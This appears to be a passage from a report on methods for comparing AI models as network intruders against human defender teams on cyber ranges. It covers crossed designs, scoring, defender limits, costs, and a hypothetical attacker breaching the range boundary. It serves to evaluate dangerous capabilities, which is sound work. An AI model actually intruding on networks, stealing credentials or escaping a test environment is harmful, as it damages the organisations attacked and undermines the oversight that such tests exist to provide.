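No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable to one used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams that had it and were vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon did. These percentages amount to about eight teams, and if the cyber weapon made no difference, the chance that all eight would have had it is less than 1%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of one. Teams that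 were only vulnerable often said the vulnerability made them more cautious.

Smaller effects were less clear. In the first scenario, about 40% of teams with the weapon put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28% of teams without it. Even with 115 teams, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

The players also brought in ideas that weren't in the briefing, even though they had a fixed scenario and a list of actions. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon planned to use one anyway, and many built their whole strategy around it.

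But the game had no live opponent, nobody judged whether a plan would have worked, and the second scenario began from the same position whatever a team had decided in the first. Schneider and colleagues made these choices so that they could compare teams directly. The game therefore shows that free decisions can be compared when all teams face the same situation, but it avoids the problem with the tip at minute 60, which comes after the attackers' earlier actions have already made the situations different.

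A cyber range could use the same kind of fresh start. After two hours, exercise control would record each attacker's score and load a prepared network in which the attacker already holds three machines and the defenders have just received a tip. Both attackers would begin the second half from the same position, and nobody would have to wait for the slower one to reach it. But the analyst would lose all her work from the first half, including any false contract she had planted, and an attacker that had spent those two hours quietly preparing a second way in would lose that too.

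## A worked comparison of two AI attackers, and whether its ranking carries over

Suppose a government institute wants to know which of two new models, A and B, is the more dangerous intruder. This question may soon come up in practice, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI models but says AISI expects to test other developers' models too. Nobody has run the illustrative plan below, and its numbers are invented unless a source is cited.

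### The plan

The institute recruits eight teams of three security analysts. Each team practices for two hours against a third attacker, then defends against A and B for four hours each, on separate days. The institute builds two equivalent networks and balances both the networks and the order of the attackers across teams.

| Teams | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A on network 1 | B on network 2 |
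| 3 and 4 | A on network 2 | B on network 1 |
| 5 and 6 | B on network 1 | A on network 2 |
| 7 and 8 | B on network 2 | A on network 1 |

In every session, the attacker starts with control of one employee's computer and tries to copy a folder of contracts and obtain an administrator's password. The defenders don't know which computer the attacker controls or which model they face. They play under one setting of each limit.

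| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Response time | A disruptive command takes effect 30 minutes after the first alert about that machine or account, or 30 minutes after the request if there was no alert |
| Toolset | Login records, file logs and alerts; commands to reset a password, disable an account, isolate a machine, disconnect a network segment and plant one decoy |
| Escalation | Isolating a machine requires traces of the intruder in two separate logs; disconnecting a segment requires two such machines |
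| Injects | One early message to measure effort and three ordinary faults, with a different list for each network |

The half-hour delay represents a typical breakout time, but results vary most when an attacker moves at about that pace. The institute should therefore start by timing both attackers on the undefended networks, and may need to choose a different delay.

Before the first session, the institute writes down the limits, the scoring and the planned analysis, and each attacker's exact version, tools, instructions and spending limit. The attacker's set-up matters because a model can work alone or direct several copies of itself. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried both, and for their most complex networks they chose copies that shared a communication channel. If A ran that way and B ran alone, the test would partly compare the set-ups. The institute should also give both models the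 same amount of tuning, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which attackers improved an AI agent's capability by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget.

The main outcome is how many of 20 listed steps each attacker completes, such as gaining control of the mail server or obtaining a working administrator password. Each step counts once, whatever route the attacker takes, even if the defenders later remove the attacker. The institute subtracts B's steps from A's for each team, averages the eight differences, and claims a ranking only if the 95% interval excludes zero. It separately reports the downtime that defenders cause.

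The range records both sides' commands on one clock, as well as the alerts, the actual time of each inject and every request that the rules delayed or refused. Every half hour, the defenders write down what they think the intruder wants. These records also give hourly scores, because a session average can hide a change in the ranking. In the simple defence game that Aref and colleagues ran, people protected slightly more data than the automated defenders in the first ten rounds, less in the next ten and more again in the last 20. The gaps were small, but rounds 11 to 20 alone would have put the automated defenders ahead.

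### Breaches and crashes

The institute also has to decide how to treat broken rules and broken equipment before anyone knows which attacker the decision would help.

If the range fails for reasons unrelated to either side, exercise control restores a copy of it saved within the previous 15 minutes and the session continues. If that is impossible, a reserve team plays both sessions from the start. When an infrastructure fault interrupted a GPT-6 Astra run, AISI left that run out of its count, as Mathur reports. This made little difference because the other 11 runs all succeeded. But in the crossed plan, leaving out one session would also waste the team's other session, since the analysis needs both.

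Leaving out interrupted runs can also bias a test whose runs differ in length. If faults are rare and occur at random, a 42.6-hour run is about 2.8 times as likely to have one as a 15.4-hour run. Counting only completed runs would then exclude more of the slower attacker's runs, especially the longest ones. Sessions of equal length avoid this problem.

An attacker's score stands if it uses up its spending limit, if it breaks the machine it works from, or if the defenders lock themselves out of their own tools. The range software refuses most forbidden commands, but a team might find a way around it, for example by logging in to the file server directly. Exercise control then undoes the action and the session continues, or ends the session if it can't undo the action. It also ends the session at once if an attacker goes outside the range.

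A session that ends early gives the attacker less time to score, so the institute compares the team's two sessions at the minute when the shorter one ended. If A strayed outside the range at minute 150, the comparison uses what A and B had each achieved by then. Someone who sees only the attackers' code names decides which rule applies. The institute publishes the result with and without the affected teams.

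### What counts as a successful defence

The institute may also want to report how often the defenders succeeded, but that rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on a commercial hacking platform to test whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable Linux machines and 15 minutes to compete. Each team had one agent attacking the opponent's machine and another defending its own. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

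| Definition of success | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 | Difference from attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 (28.3%) | |
| Defence: repaired at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) | Significant (p = 0.02) |
| Defence: repaired a flaw and kept all services up | 11 (23.9%) | Not significant (p = 0.81) |
| Defence: also kept the opponent out | 7 (15.2%) | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

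The defenders did nearly twice as well as the attackers under the loosest definition and about half as well under the strictest, though chance could explain the latter difference. The paper describes the stricter comparisons as near-parity, but the data don't establish this, because the 95% interval under the strictest definition runs from a four-point advantage for defence to a 30-point advantage for attack.

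The published match results also support a definition in which a defence succeeds whenever the opponent fails to get in. By that definition, 33 of the 46 defences succeeded (72%). But 16 of those 33 teams had repaired nothing, so their opponents presumably failed for other reasons. Opponents got into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had repaired a flaw (32%), and 5 of the 21 on which it hadn't (24%). Teams that made repairs were no better at keeping intruders out. Perhaps obvious flaws were easy both to repair and to exploit, or the repairs often came too late.

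Combining attack and defence into one score didn't help much either. Only 11 matches had a winner, and in eight of them the winner captured no flags and won because its services stayed up longer.

The same problem can reverse a ranking of attackers. Suppose A copied the contracts in two of eight sessions and B in four, so B looks more dangerous. But in five of the six sessions where A failed, the defenders stopped it only by taking the file server offline for hours. They had to do this in only one of the four sessions where B failed. If a successful defence also has to keep the server running, the defenders succeeded once against A and three times against B, so A looks more dangerous.

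The plan therefore needs to define a successful defence before the first session. A reasonable definition is that the attacker copies no contracts and the company's essential services stay up at least 95% of the time. The institute should also run each attacker from the same starting point without defenders, so that it doesn't credit the defence with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

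Balassone and colleagues couldn't explain why a few of the attacks failed. The attacker might have missed the flaw, bungled the attack, met a good defence or done nothing. The researchers also had to steer some agents by hand when a connection tool failed, and limits on access to the model slowed the agents down. In the institute's test, staff should give neither attacker any help, and the range should record how quickly each model responds, because the institute could otherwise mistake a slow connection for a weak attacker.

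### What the people cost

The institute chose four-hour sessions because people are expensive. Suppose it had instead kept three defenders on watch throughout the Zero Energy runs, and each run had lasted the median time Help Net Security reports for its model. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours and 11 of 42.6 hours come to about 653 hours, or about 1,960 person-hours. At $50 an hour, the defenders would cost about $98,000, compared with about $6,700 for the models at the published median costs.

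These figures are rough, since a median is not an average and defenders would change the length of the runs. A good team might end an attack in an hour, but defended runs could also take longer. The stronger AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* made the attacker take about three times as long on the corporate network.

Staffing full-length runs would also interfere with the design. A 42.6-hour run needs six eight-hour shifts of three defenders, or up to 18 people, and most of them would see only part of the attack. If eight teams faced both Astra models at full length, the sessions would take 8 × (15.4 + 42.6) × 3 = 1,392 person-hours. The four-hour sessions take 16 × 4 × 3 = 192 person-hours, plus 48 for practice. Having two members of exercise control in each real session adds 128 person-hours.

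### Four hours from a prepared foothold

If the institute had cut Zero Energy off after four hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have looked no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, Engadget reports, so none of its 12 successes would have been recorded.

The plan avoids this by giving both attackers control of an employee's computer at the start, which security testers call assumed compromise. The router fault in Zero Energy produced something similar by accident, though those models still had no login. With a prepared foothold, the interesting part of an attack fits into an afternoon, and every team can face both attackers. Both also start from the same position, which they might never have reached at the same time on their own.

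The institute cannot see whether the defenders would have noticed the break-in itself. An attacker that breaks in noisily starts with the same clean record as one that breaks in quietly. The institute could add traces of an earlier break-in to the logs, but it would then have to decide how noisy that break-in had been.

An attacker that had broken in by itself would also know things about the network that a prepared foothold doesn't provide. The institute can make up for this by giving both attackers the same notes, with a map and a few passwords. The notes shouldn't come from one of A's earlier runs, because notes that A wrote for itself may suit A better than B.

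The window also favours fast attackers. Four hours is 26% of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and only 9% of GPT-6 Astra's. An attacker that planned to wait a day before acting would score close to zero.

A ranking of attackers that start from the foothold may not hold for the whole attack. Suppose A gets from the internet to an employee's computer in 90% of attempts and B in 30%. Once there, A copies the contracts in 40% of sessions against defenders and B in 60%. The institute's test would rank B first, but over the whole attack A succeeds in 36% of attempts (0.9 × 0.4) and B in 18% (0.3 × 0.6).

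The institute can measure the entry rates cheaply by running the earlier stage without defenders. Multiplying the rates assumes that defenders would not have stopped the break-in and that how an attacker gets in does not affect what happens later. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the calculation would at least show whether the choice of starting point could determine the ranking.

### When lifting a limit reverses the ranking

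The fourth premise is that an attacker that wins under limits also wins without them. Results from tests without human defenders mildly support the idea that rankings carry over from one test to another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of hacking tasks. On tasks that involve real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult group. On CyScenarioBench, another set of tests, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%, and Zero Energy separated the two models completely.

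Astra came first wherever either model succeeded, but its lead ranged from 15 percentage points to 100. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also an easy test of whether a ranking carries over. Two rival models with different styles of attack could be much closer, and a small lead is easier to reverse.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared five models as attackers on undefended networks but tested only one of them against defenders, so they missed a chance to test whether a ranking holds when the defence changes.

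A reversal can happen when a limit protects one attacker's weakness. Suppose A averages 12 steps under the limits and B averages eight. A is fast and noisy, and the half-hour delay gives it time to leave each machine before the defenders can isolate it. In free play, the teams isolate machines within ten minutes, so A completes only six steps. B is quieter, loses little when the delay goes, and completes seven. The attacker-by-limit interaction measures how much the limits changed A's lead:

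interaction = (A − B under limits) − (A − B in free play) = 4 − (−1) = 5

The ranking reverses whenever the interaction is larger than the lead under limits.

To check for this, the institute could recruit eight more teams and randomly divide all 16 into three groups. Eight teams play under the original limits. Four play with the delay cut to five minutes and the other limits unchanged. The last four play freely, with any tool a security team normally has and no permission ladder or event list. Every team still faces both attackers in balanced order.

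The free-play sessions can show that the ranking depends on the limits, and the sessions with a short delay can suggest whether the delay is the reason. The logs can help the institute choose which limit to loosen. If teams asked to isolate A's machines 12 minutes after the alert, and A usually moved on during the 18 minutes they then had to wait, the delay is the obvious limit to try loosening.

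Four free-play teams are enough to detect only a large reversal. With the invented variances from the earlier example, the difference between A and B has a variance of 2 × 13 = 26 across teams, so the standard error of A's lead in free play is √(26/4) = 2.55 steps with four teams. If the limits halve the error, as that example optimistically assumed, the standard error with eight limited teams is 0.90. The standard error of the interaction is then √(2.55² + 0.90²) = 2.70 steps.

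If lifting the limits changed A's true lead by ten steps, the check would detect the change about 96% of the time. It would detect the five-step change in the example only about 46% of the time, even though that change is enough to put B ahead. Both figures are somewhat too high because they use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate with so few teams.

If the check found no change, the 95% interval would still extend 5.3 steps in each direction. A's lead under limits was only four steps, so the institute couldn't rule out that the lead disappears in free play or that B moves ahead. Even if it knew the lead under limits exactly, it would need 25 free-play teams to narrow the interval to two steps in each direction. With that many teams, it could rank the attackers from free play and would hardly need the limited sessions.

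Simple counts have the same weakness. If all four free-play teams stopped A with a response the limits forbade, and none of the eight limited teams stopped it, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference (p = 0.002 by Fisher's exact test). But if none of the four stopped A, the true proportion of free-play teams that could stop it might still be as high as 53%.

A reversal wouldn't necessarily make the limited result wrong. Some companies take half an hour to isolate a machine, and A may be more dangerous to them. The institute would have to report that A is more dangerous to slow teams and B to fast ones.

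### Two other ways to spend the same money

With its checks, the plan now has 32 sessions. Each four-hour session costs $600 for the three defenders, at $50 an hour each, and about $42 for the model, at Zero Energy's rates. The total is roughly $20,500, excluding practice and exercise control.

The institute could instead write a scripted defender, run both attackers against it many times, and keep a few free-play sessions as a check. Eight free-play sessions would cost about $5,100. If the script took an expert 100 hours to write, the remaining money would buy about 240 scripted runs. The institute could also skip both limits and scripts, and put all 16 teams into crossed free play.

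| Plan for about $20,500 | Sessions | Standard error of A's lead in the main comparison | Standard error of A's lead in free play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits with checks | 16 limited, 8 with a short delay, 8 free | 0.90 steps under limits | 2.55 steps |
| Scripts with a check | about 240 scripted, 8 free | 0.39 steps against the script | 2.55 steps |
| Crossed free play | 32 free | 1.27 steps | 1.27 steps |

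For a single comparison of two attackers, crossed free play looks best. It measures the lead the institute wants to know, twice as precisely as either set of four-team checks. It also comes closest to Haigh's question about a capable security operations team.

If the institute dropped the checks and put all 16 teams under limits, the standard error would fall to 0.64 steps, half of the 1.27 in free play. But the limited result would estimate the free-play lead more accurately on average than free play would only if the limits changed A's lead by less than about 1.1 steps. The institute doesn't have the resources for a check that could confirm that. If only the ranking matters, a lead that shrinks without changing sign does less harm, but the institute would still need free play to confirm that the sign stays the same.

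Even this comparison favors the limits, because it assumes that they halve the error. If the attackers' own runs vary as much as Claude Mythos Preview's did on The Last Ones, 16 teams in free play give a standard error of 2.42 steps. If limits then made every team equally good against each attacker but left the attackers' own variation unchanged, the standard error would fall only to 2.32 steps. Most of the uncertainty would come from variation between the attackers' runs, and reducing it would take more sessions.

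Scripts are the better choice when the institute has to rank many models over several years. With ten models, each team in a crossed design would have to defend ten times, but the institute can run a script against each new model on the day it arrives. Scripts also suit attackers whose results vary a lot from run to run, because each extra run costs only about $42. If a pilot shows that a simple rule predicts what human teams do, even against attackers that weren't used to write the rule, then replacing the teams with a script loses little. Occasional free-play sessions can then check whether the script has missed something large.

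Limiting the defenders is the better choice when the test is about defenders who have those limits in practice, such as a bank's team that must follow the bank's own rule about isolating servers. The institute can copy that rule into the test, and the ranking doesn't have to carry over to teams with more freedom.

Limits can also make a comparison informative when free play would not. If unrestricted teams disconnect the whole network at the first alert, both attackers will score one or two steps in every session. A rule against disconnecting everything, or a penalty for it, keeps the attack going long enough to compare the attackers. A short free-play pilot would show whether teams behave this way before the institute pays for 32 sessions.
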